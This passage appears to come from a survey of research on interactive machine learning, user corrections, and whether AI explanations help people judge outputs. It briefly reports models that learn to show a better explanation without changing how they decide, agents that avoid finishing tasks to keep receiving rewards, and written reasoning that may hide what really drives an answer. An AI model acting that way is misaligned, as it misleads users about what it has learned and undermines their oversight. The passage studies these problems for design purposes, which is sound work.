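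Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "wolf" because of the snow in the background. CAIPI shows the user the photograph, the label and the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. If the label were wrong, the user would correct it. Here the label is right for the wrong reason, so the user marks the snow as irrelevant. CAIPI then adds copies of the photograph to the training set, still labelled "wolf" but with the snowy pixels randomised, and retrains the model. Because the snow no longer goes with the label in those copies, the model should rely on it less.

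Teso and Kersting tested these copies on pictures of clothes with a small patch in one corner, whose shade indicated the right answer in training but was random in the test. A network trained without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%. The simulated users never made a mistake, and they corrected every one of the tens of thousands of training pictures, which no person would do by hand.

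Real people seem able to give this kind of feedback, at least on an easy task. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 713 participants saw blurred photographs with a box marking where a classifier had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Their corrections were generally good, and seeing the classifier's mistakes early or late made little difference. The classifier was fictitious, so the experiments could not test whether the corrections would have improved it. Most people can recognise a face, so the results may not extend to tasks that require training, such as marking the relevant part of an X-ray.

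CAIPI follows the principles only in part. Its explanations are actionable but less sound than EluciDebug's, because they come from LIME, a method that repeatedly alters parts of the input, measures how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it 10 times and kept the parts it selected most often. The explanations are also incomplete, because each covers a single prediction. In their 2022 overview, Teso and colleagues concluded that no general method yet satisfied all the principles.

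### When only the explanation changes

A system can use a correction by retraining the model on altered copies, or by adding a penalty during training whenever the model's explanation highlights something the user has marked as irrelevant. The penalty needs no extra data, but the model may learn to produce a better explanation without changing how it makes decisions.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared the two approaches on pictures of clothes placed over photographic backgrounds. They added three kinds of misleading clue to the training set: a coloured patch, a background that correlated with the label, and a tint over the whole image. Training on the object without its background, which is close to what CAIPI does, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the clues were no longer reliable. Methods that acted on the explanation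 raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, though they increased the share of the explanation that fell on the right object by up to 14 points.

If a user marks the snow and the highlight moves to the wolf, but the model still relies on the snow, this may be worse for the user than a system that openly ignores feedback. People judge a model by such displays. In a small questionnaire study by Teso and Kersting, 17 students watched a classifier make the same series of predictions with different explanations. When the explanations settled on the right rule, 65% believed that the classifier had learned it, compared with 35% when they saw no explanations and 12% when the explanations stayed wrong. A design that acts on corrections should therefore also show a change in the model's behaviour, for example by testing it on photographs of wolves without snow.

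Altered copies have drawbacks too. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) used simulated corrections to make a classifier rely on the person in a photograph rather than the surroundings. CAIPI's best setting for accuracy raised it from 74.6% to 75.4%, a difference of about two pictures in a test set of 257. The setting whose explanations matched the person most closely lowered it to 66.1%. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the classifier stopped using clues that happened to work on these photographs, but a user who saw the drop might well undo the correction.

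### Correcting concepts

Some mistakes are not confined to a region that a user could mark. In the experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, removing the background did little about the tint, because the tint also covered the object. To correct such a mistake, the user must be able to refer to colour itself.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) tested this on computer-generated scenes. One class of scenes always contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was always grey in the training scenes but could be any colour in the test scenes. Showing an ordinary network which objects mattered raised its accuracy over three classes of scene only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The correction could direct the network to the cube but could not specify that its colour was irrelevant.

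They then used a model that first describes each object by its shape, size, colour and material, and bases its decision on that description. When simulated users corrected its reasons in those terms, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 91.3%. Users could also give one general rule, never to rely on the colour grey, which raised accuracy on the class with the grey cube from 53% to 83.5%. Accuracy over all three classes rose only to 83.3%, however. These averages imply that the model got worse at the other two classes, which a user would want to know before keeping the rule.

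Concept bottleneck models use a similar design. They first estimate whether human-readable concepts are present, then predict from those estimates, so a user can overrule a concept and immediately get a new prediction. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model mislabelled a picture as "barbershop" because it had detected a barbershop sign that wasn't there, and deleting that concept corrected the label. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding a single concept raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes that the model most often got wrong. However, the added concept came from the correct class, and a user who could supply it would often already know the answer. These corrections also fix only the current prediction and don't update the model.

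Even an accurate correction can make a prediction worse. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of some models dipped partway through a series of accurate corrections. It attributes the dips to leakage, in which the score for a concept also carries other information that the model depends on. Training the models to limit leakage made accuracy rise steadily with each group of corrections.

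The number of concepts is another obstacle. Models that find their own concepts often use hundreds or thousands, and *Chat-CBM* (2025) argues that users cannot realistically find the one to change. This is the same conflict between explaining the model completely and not overwhelming the user, on a much larger scale than EluciDebug's few dozen words. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants using such models made fewer corrections over time, apparently because they had learned how the model behaved. But they had to learn this by changing concepts one after another and watching the result, which may be impractical in ordinary work.

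### Correcting explanations in words

Language gives users a more familiar way to correct a system. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes a system that people teach by demonstrating an activity and talking through it. The system presents what it has learned as a narrated demonstration, and people correct it in the same form. This follows the advice to let users correct a system through its explanations. Of 20 users, 18 found the system easy to correct, and the programs it had learned became about 17% more complete, although most users had time for only one round of feedback.

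Users can also edit a language model's written reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that arranges the reasoning as a hierarchy of topics and lets the user add, remove or clarify points before the model answers. An office agent with this design might list "the cheapest hotel is best" among its assumptions, and the manager could delete it before the agent booked anything. Participants in a 16-person study could quickly spot and interrupt mistaken reasoning. However, the written reasoning may not include everything that determines the answer, so a deleted assumption could still influence it.

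*VERS* (2026) tries to act on the model's internal state instead. One component describes that state in text, and the experimenters edit the description. A second component converts the original and edited texts back into numbers, and the difference between them is used to shift the model's state. At points where the next paragraph rarely began with doubt about the reasoning so far, an edit that introduced doubt raised the share that did from 8.8% to 35.1%. Where the next paragraph usually began with doubt, an edit telling the model to continue lowered the share from 96.5% to 74.2%. A random shift of the same size had little effect in either case, so the content of the edit mattered. These were single, deliberately weak edits. At that strength, a user who told the model to continue at such a point would still see the next paragraph begin with doubt about three times out of four.

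## How much control users should have over what a system learns

Users can change what a system learns by editing its explanations, labeling its output, adding examples, setting rules or saying what they want in plain words. People generally like having these controls, but their corrections don't reliably improve the system. Someone who corrects one case usually can't see how the change affects other cases.

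### The train, inspect and correct cycle

In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Fails and Olsen (2003) proposed a cycle in which the user trains a classifier, looks at its output and corrects it. Their tool, Crayons, let designers of camera-based interfaces build a classifier by painting on images.

In one example, a designer wants the program to pick out a hand in an image. The designer paints a few strokes over the skin and a few over the background, and the classifier labels every pixel. It first labels too much of the hand as background, so the designer paints over more of the skin it mislabeled. The classifier then finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin. A third round of painting corrects that.

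The cycle works only if training is fast. Fails and Olsen contrasted this cycle with classical machine learning, in which experts chose a few features carefully and could wait days for a classifier. Crayons computed more than 150 features for each pixel and the algorithm selected among them, so designers didn't need to know what a feature was. Twenty images could supply over a million training pixels, but designers painted only where they saw mistakes, which came to roughly 100,000 pixels.

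The cycle also depends on people noticing the model's mistakes. For *Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications*, Feng and McDonald (2023) had 27 user experience professionals train a model to tell dog breeds apart with Teachable Machine, a Google tool that needs no programming. The researchers chose one test photograph because the model would misclassify it, and some participants didn't notice the error.

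### What people do when they teach a system

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) collects case studies in which users broke the assumptions behind a learning algorithm. Some algorithms learn from rewards a person gives after each action, and people give more positive rewards than negative ones. An agent that maximizes total reward may then avoid finishing its task, because finishing ends the rewards. Knox and Stone found that this bias led many simulated agents to avoid the goal people were teaching them to reach.

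In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. They could reward it for what it had just done but couldn't tell it what to do next. Some rewarded objects the robot hadn't touched yet, such as an empty bowl it was about to need. The researchers changed the algorithm to treat these rewards as guidance, and the robot learned significantly better.

People also want to give a system more feedback than "right" or "wrong". In 2007, Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and let them respond however they liked. The roughly 500 responses included suggestions for new features, different weights for existing ones and changes to the information the program took from the text.

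Training a system can also change the person who trains it. A professional cellist training a program to recognise her gestures discovered her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Students who used the same program sometimes changed their goals to fit what it could learn. Adjusting goals this way is harmless in music, but a manager who starts filing mail the way an automatic sorter does has lost some control without noticing.

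### Controls and what each one changes

The table lists seven controls that the user of an email sorter or an office agent might have.

| Control | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Move one message to the finance folder | Adds a training case, but leaves the model to infer the reason |
| Example | Supply ten old invoices | Adds cases the model may not have met |
| Feature weight | Make "invoice" count more towards finance | Every prediction for a message that contains the word |
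| Rule | "Never archive mail from the bank" | Usually the final output, whatever the model predicts |
| Setting | Accept more spam to avoid losing real mail | How sure the model must be before the program acts |
| Plain-language instruction | "Keep replies under 100 words" | The text that a language model responds to |
| Stored memory | "Prefers morning flights" | The text that the application adds to later conversations |

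A setting can improve results without changing what the model has learned. Suppose deleting a real message is nine times as bad as letting a spam message through, and the sorter estimates the probability of spam as *p*. Deleting the message then has an expected harm of 9(1 − *p*), and keeping it has an expected harm of *p*. Deleting is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.9.

Few users would want to work out how to adjust a classifier to get the balance of errors they want. ManiMatrix, a 2010 prototype by Kapoor and colleagues, did this for them. It displayed a table of the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, and users clicked arrows to ask for fewer errors of a particular kind. People new to machine learning could quickly get the balance they wanted.

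Feature weights are harder to use well. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which people could ask a text classifier why it had made a prediction and then adjust the weights of the words responsible. Most participants made the classifier significantly more accurate, but all ran into difficulties. They struggled to choose among thousands of words and to understand why adjusting one word changed the predictions for messages that seemed unrelated.

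### Dudley and Kristensson's principles

Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed six principles for designing these interfaces. They started from four difficulties: users are inconsistent, their actions don't reliably show what they mean, they can't easily predict how the model will respond, and it isn't obvious when training is finished.

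The first principle is to make the task's goals and constraints explicit. Users who don't know what a model cannot learn may waste effort on errors that their corrections can't fix. They may also pursue a badly chosen score instead of the goal. When CueFlik, a tool for training image classifiers, displayed a plot of the model's reliability, people began trying to maximise the plotted value.

The interface should also help users understand the model's uncertainty, so that they don't expect perfect results during training or afterwards. Even one odd result in a category can confuse people who assume that computers are exact.

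Another principle is to capture intent rather than input. ReGroup, a program that helps people build contact groups, treats skipping a suggested person as a sign that the person doesn't belong, though the user may have been in a hurry. CueFlik reduced such ambiguity by showing only the best and worst matches for a category, which steered people towards clear cases.

The remaining principles are to present data efficiently, offer rich ways of interacting and keep the user engaged. People review output in every round, so even a few seconds saved by a better display add up. Rich interaction includes sketching on an image, editing a sample and being able to undo. Engagement matters because people tire of trivial labelling and repeated yes-or-no questions, and will stop when the gain no longer seems worth the effort.

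Dudley and Kristensson drew the principles from user studies and general interface theory, and some of their reasoning was untested. For example, they suggested that people would choose better corrections if they understood the overall task, but wrote that this needed investigation. The principles don't specify how much control is enough.

### A small amount of control

People seem to need very little control over a system to accept it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had 288 people predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test. The researchers made a statistical model available and told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

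Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to use either its unaltered forecasts or their own. The share was 73% among those who could overrule the model for 10 of the 20 students, and 76% among those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. Both of these groups made more accurate forecasts and earned more money for them than the group that couldn't change the model's forecasts.

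A second study with 816 people varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, and these three figures did not differ significantly. Participants who could move forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by only 1.33 on average.

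Forecasts improved because more people used the model, and the adjustments may not have helped at all. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often made algorithmic forecasts worse by adjusting them. A tight limit on adjustments keeps this damage small, since a change of two percentiles can add at most two percentiles to a forecast's error.

However, participants adjusted individual forecasts without changing the model. Adjusting one student's rank affects only that student, whereas giving a word a new weight in an email sorter affects every later message that contains that word. The result is a good reason to let people modify a system's output, but it doesn't show that they should be able to retrain the system.

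### Why satisfaction does not show that a control works

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested how people react to explanations with and without a way to give feedback. In two online experiments with 180 people each, participants reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Half the participants saw the three most influential words in each email highlighted. In each half, some participants could give no feedback, some could confirm or correct the label, and some could name three words that the classifier should use.

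The classifier in the first experiment was right 76.5% of the time. Highlighting the words it relied on made people more frustrated and less trusting, mostly because it exposed how poor the classifier was. Letting people give either kind of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback had the worst experience because the two effects added up. Being unable to give feedback did not bother them measurably more than it bothered people who saw no explanation.

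In the second experiment, the classifier was right 94.4% of the time, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. The advice never to explain without letting users give feedback is therefore best supported for systems that often make mistakes.

None of the feedback changed the classifier during the sessions. The researchers told participants that it would learn from their feedback after the 20 emails, so the opportunity to give feedback reduced frustration before the feedback changed any predictions. When the researchers later applied the feedback, accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words. If a company collected such feedback and ignored it, its users would be about as satisfied, but its product would be worse.

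In a 2018 study of social media feeds, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, people often blamed themselves.

But giving feedback can also lower people's trust in a model and their estimate of its accuracy, even when the model improves, according to a 2020 finding by Honeycutt and colleagues reported in *Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022). Smith-Renner and colleagues saw part of this effect in their first experiment, where people who suggested words rated the classifier as less accurate than people who gave no feedback. This is probably because people notice more mistakes when they are looking for them. Designers therefore have to measure the system's output, rather than rely on users' opinions, to find out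 whether a control works.

### When corrections make the system worse

In 2007, Ahn and colleagues tested a news service that let readers see and edit the profile of interests it used to choose articles. Readers liked the control and trusted the service more, but their edits could make its recommendations worse. Wu and colleagues reported a similar problem in a 2019 study where people chose which words a classifier should use to tell positive from negative text. On average, their choices did not improve the classifier, and they could make it less accurate on new text because people had fitted it too closely to the examples in front of them.

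Suppose, for example, that an email sorter handles 40 messages containing the word "statement", 10 from the bank and 30 newsletters. The user finds one bank statement in the newsletter folder and tells the sorter to treat the word as a strong sign that a message is about finance. This corrects at most 10 messages and may misfile 30, but the user sees only the one that is now in the right place.

Corrections also go wrong when the user doesn't know the answer. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had 36 people teach a model to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants labeled the cases where the model's predictions were least certain. One group saw only a profile with details such as age and occupation, another also saw the model's prediction, and a third also saw the prediction and a chart of the features behind it.

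The charts helped participants who had done well in practice rounds label more accurately. They made participants who had done badly less accurate, because those participants became more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. These results are tentative because each group had only 12 people, and the effect on the model was too small to detect. Still, a model that learns from labels it has influenced may become more confident in its mistakes.

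The study also shows that corrections can stop improving a model. Each participant labeled cases for an untrained model and for one already trained on 200 correct labels. Twenty new labels raised the untrained model's accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points, but changed the trained model's accuracy, which was already about 80%, by no more than 0.2 points. The cases the trained model selected for labeling were so hard that people labeled only 54% to 59% of them correctly.

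Explanations were more useful for judging the model than for labelling. Among people who saw the charts, average trust was 2.42 out of 5 for the untrained model and 2.99 for the trained one. Trust did not rise in the other groups, so those participants had less reason to think they could stop labelling.

The right amount of control therefore depends partly on what the user knows. The manager is the authority on which folder an invoice belongs in, so a sorter should generally accept that correction. On a question of fact, such as an applicant's likely performance, the manager may be wrong. A system can then weigh the correction against other evidence or send hard cases to people with more expertise. Dudley and Kristensson report that one tool for reviewing medical research was designed to send hard cases to such people. Systems should be more cautious about learning from a correction when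 many people share the model, because one manager's preference for graduates of a particular university could affect applicants to other departments.

### Previews, tests and undo

A preview can show the side effects of a correction before the user commits to it. The email sorter could list all 40 messages that contain "statement" and mark the ones that would move. ManiMatrix similarly marked decreases in its table of errors in red and increases in green, so a user who asked for fewer errors of one kind could see at once which other errors increased.

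A preview covers only existing messages, so the designer needs a held-out test to estimate how the sorter will treat new mail. This test measures accuracy on cases not used in training. Dudley and Kristensson describe a 2009 study by Talbot and colleagues in which one participant's model had the highest accuracy on its training data but did not do well on the test data.

The test set must be large enough to detect the change. The dog-breed exercise had two test photographs per breed, so with two breeds a single error lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. With 200 messages, a single error lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. Only the user can supply the right answers for a personal sorter, and labeling 200 messages is a lot to ask, but the program could set aside messages the user has already filed and use them as the test set.

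In 2010, Amershi and others tested the value of undo by adding undo, redo and a history of earlier models to CueFlik. People who had these tools made more changes and produced better models in the same time. One participant compared working without them to typing without a backspace key. A history is most useful if it records test results alongside the changes, since a user may not notice for a week that a correction did harm.

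The interface should also show people when the system has not applied their feedback. This is the minimum required by the rule that a system should always honour corrections. In the first hockey experiment, 53% of the people who had given no feedback still expected the classifier to classify a previously misfiled email correctly. Some thought such programs simply improve with use. A short message such as "This moves one message and does not change future sorting" would correct that belief and prompt the user to look for another control.

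### Correcting a language-model assistant

Most of these experiments used small models that could retrain in seconds, but a language-model assistant usually isn't retrained when a user corrects it. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) distinguishes fine-tuning, which updates a model's parameters, from prompting, which changes its behaviour without updating them. When a manager tells the office agent "I never take flights before eight", the sentence becomes part of the prompt. The agent will have no record of it in a new conversation unless the application has saved it.

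Applications save a user's preferences as standing instructions, which the user writes, or as memories, which the application may write itself from earlier conversations. In the simplest design, both are notes that the application adds to later prompts. These notes are easier to control than the weights in a classifier because the user can read, reword or delete a note, and deletion takes effect without retraining. Deleting a note does not undo any training that the provider has already done on the original conversation.

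It is much easier to read a note that an agent has stored than to see how the note affects the agent's behaviour. Liao and Vaughan point out that a language model may respond differently to the same prompt, interpret similar prompts inconsistently and change its behaviour when the provider updates it. An agent could therefore store the note "no flights before eight" and still book a flight at seven.

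Testing a note takes more than one trial for the same reason. Suppose the agent follows the flight rule in 80% of bookings. A single trial would miss the problem four times out of five, while five independent trials would reveal it about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). An application could run these trials itself by planning several past trips with and without the note and showing the manager what changed.

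The problem of inferring intent also arises with memories. A manager who asks for the cheapest hotel on one trip may be short of money that month, but the application may save "prefers cheap hotels" and apply it for years. The application should show each new note to the user, who should be able to limit it to one trip, project or client. The user should also be able to see which notes the application supplied for a task, because someone who has forgotten a saved preference will otherwise struggle to connect a poor booking with it.

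People can correct errors they can easily see, as Hippo's users did with its written reasoning, but the Python programmers who supervised a coding agent missed most of its hidden defects. An assistant that learns only from its user's corrections will receive none for defects the user misses, and may treat the user's silence as approval.

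## Whether explanations help people judge an AI system's output

In most experiments, explanations have made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Designers often add explanations in the hope that good reasons will lead users to accept right answers and bad reasons will expose wrong ones, since users can correct only the mistakes they notice.

### Higher accuracy without better judgement

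An explanation can make people more accurate without helping them tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the office agent is right about 90 of 100 invoices, and its explanations raise the manager's acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong recommendations. The manager then accepts nine more right recommendations and one more wrong one, a net gain of eight correct decisions. If the agent were right about only 50 invoices, the manager would accept five more of each, and the manager's accuracy would not change.

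*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies of AI advice that came with explanations. In nearly all of them, people did better with the advice than alone, but the AI would have done better still on its own. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the two together 75%.

They therefore tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short written argument for the law questions. People judging reviews earned a bonus for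 accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

People were right about the beer reviews 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy beyond showing the answer and confidence on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, so they may have learned to distrust it.

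Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the AI's second most likely answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI's uncertain advice less often, but their final accuracy did not improve, since they still had to find the right answer themselves. Users still liked the explanations. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw this version with text highlighted by a researcher found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

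Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled many experiments and found that people classified things better with explained AI advice than without it, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation made little difference. Explanations do seem to affect trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Higher trust is therefore no better evidence than user satisfaction that an explanation works.

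### Checking an answer instead of solving the problem

A maze shows how an explanation can help. Someone told only that exit C is the way out of a large maze must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If they are also shown a coloured line from the start to exit C, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that picked the correct exit out of four 80% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation, a line showing the AI's route to the exit it picked. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers and chose the correct exit more often. The line made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, which took less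 effort to solve unaided.

Another group got the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no explanation. The list gave the same information as the line, but readers had to trace each step on the maze themselves. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct maze was 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer, often without being aware of it.

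This may be why so many earlier explanations failed. In the carbohydrate experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, assessing the AI's account of the ingredients took about as much effort as judging the meal, so people had little reason to check it.

In the most obvious version of the maze display, the line turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers may not be zero. It would also make little sense as a product, because a system that can detect where its path crosses a wall could reject the path before showing it.

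*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general theory that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation made the answer easy to check, people and AI together did better than either alone. They also did better in three of the others, but did just as well there without the explanations. In the remaining 21 they did not do better. The pattern fits the theory well, but it rests on only five results with easily checked answers, and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking.

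An AI system that is usually wrong can still be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy. Their AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise every correct answer. They accept those answers and classify the remaining images themselves, still with 80% accuracy, which raises their overall accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

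The same format of explanation can let people check an AI system's answer in one task but not in another. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted biography that names Ulm is enough to check the answer. But highlighted praise for the special effects doesn't show whether a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The reader still has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

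Some explanations can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. In a maze, a valid path proves that an exit can be reached, but if the path shown goes through a wall, the exit may still be reachable by another route. A path to one exit doesn't help a person judge which of three exits is nearest, though Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each would. No explanation can allow a full check of a forecast, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on information that is unavailable to both the judge and the model.

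If the office agent recommends holding an invoice because the bank account has changed, it can show the old and new account numbers side by side, and the manager can check the claim in seconds. But if it predicts that a job applicant will perform poorly, the manager can check the facts about the applicant's past but not the prediction.

### Fluent explanations and cited sources

Language models explain their answers by default, usually in clear, confident prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such prose helps. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned above a certain income. All saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also saw its explanation, written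 in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

Explanations did not significantly affect accuracy. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and an unplanned analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. With the most persuasive explanations, people followed the model less often than with neutral ones and took longer to decide, which suggests the persuasion was excessive. These results fit the verification argument, since a paragraph about a student's study habits and absences can make a prediction sound reasonable without letting the reader check whether the student passed.

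Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that showed participants an AI's answer and then its explanation. Participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after they saw the answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose over the three stages. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by copying its answers.

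Citing sources gives readers something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered hard yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional language model that was right half the time. The model gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The first two columns of figures in the table are the study's results. The last two, calculated from those results, show how often people would be right overall with a model of a given accuracy.

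| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People right, if the model is right 50% of the time | People right, if the model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

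Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants accepted many wrong answers. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as designers had hoped explanations would.

The best design depends on how accurate the model is. If people behaved the same way whatever the model's accuracy, showing sources alone would give the best results up to an accuracy of about 57%, and adding an explanation would help above that. The explanation helps at high accuracy because it makes people agree with the model more often, and an accurate model is usually right.

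Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't open any of the linked sources. When the model was wrong, people who opened at least one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. The links may not explain all of this difference, because careful people may be more likely to click. Even those who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. One likely reason is that the links led to whole web pages, so readers had to find the relevant sentence themselves. Quoting that sentence beside the claim should make it easier to check, though the experiment didn't test this.

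Real products also cite pages that don't support the claim or don't exist. Some participants wrote that they found an answer more credible simply because it had sources, so such citations could increase overreliance.

An AI system's explanation sometimes contradicts its answer. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The model wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations had contradictions like this, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 wrong answers had such contradictions, and those questions may have differed in other ways. Software could look for contradictions and highlight them so that readers don't have to compare every figure.

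### What makes an explanation meaningful to its reader

People have to understand an explanation before they can use it to check anything. Much of the advice on making explanations understandable comes from a review by Tim Miller, who later proposed evaluative AI. He drew on social science research about how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect a few relevant causes rather than all of them. They also explain things in conversation, so the listener can ask for more.

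When a manager asks why an AI agent held an invoice, they usually want to know why it didn't pay the invoice as it normally would. "The bank account differs from the one on last month's invoice" answers that question, while a list of 40 factors with their weights doesn't. The shorter answer is less complete, but completeness matters less here than it would if the manager were going to edit the agent's rules.

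A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) presents a system that produces such explanations from a decision tree. Each route through the tree's questions ends in a prediction, so the system can compare the route a case took with one that leads to a different prediction.

Suppose an agent uses a decision tree that first checks whether an invoice's bank account is on file. If it is, the agent pays the invoice. If the account is new, the agent holds the invoice only if the amount is over €1,000. The agent would hold a €1,400 invoice with a new account, and this decision has two counterfactuals. The agent would have paid if the account had been on file, or if the amount had been €1,000 or less.

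In Sokol and Flach's system, users can ask "What if?" questions and restrict which facts may change. A manager who knows that the amount is correct could exclude it and ask only about the other facts. Sokol and Flach suggest similar adjustments for pictures. Methods such as LIME divide a photograph into patches of similar colour, and a patch may cover half a dog's ear. If users could merge patches into a whole ear or tail, they could ask about a part of the picture that means something to them.

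Someone who can ask any number of "What if?" questions can work out the system's rules and exploit them. A fraudulent supplier who learned about the €1,000 limit would send several smaller invoices. Employees who supervise the agent may therefore need more detailed answers than outsiders should get.

A counterfactual also describes only the system's rule, which may be a bad one. Knowing that the agent would have paid a smaller invoice doesn't help the manager judge whether this one is genuine. The counterfactual about the bank account is more useful because it points to a fact the manager can check by phoning the supplier.

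In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed 146 papers and found broad support for Miller's points among designers. The guidelines they collected recommend plain language, detail that suits the reader's expertise, and ways to explore an explanation or ask for more. For example, a doctor may need to see the relevant patient data beside the explanation, while a patient may need a summary without technical terms. Cappuccio and colleagues also warn that designs that seem effective to developers often don't suit users, so designers should involve users early.

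The evidence for these guidelines mostly concerns what users think of an explanation. Only 14 of the papers measured task performance, while trust was measured at least twice as often. Interactive explanations also take longer to use and can reinforce people's biases, as Fok and Weld point out. Designers can reasonably follow the guidelines to make an explanation understandable, but they still have to test whether it helps users catch more wrong answers.

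### When an explanation leaves out the real reason

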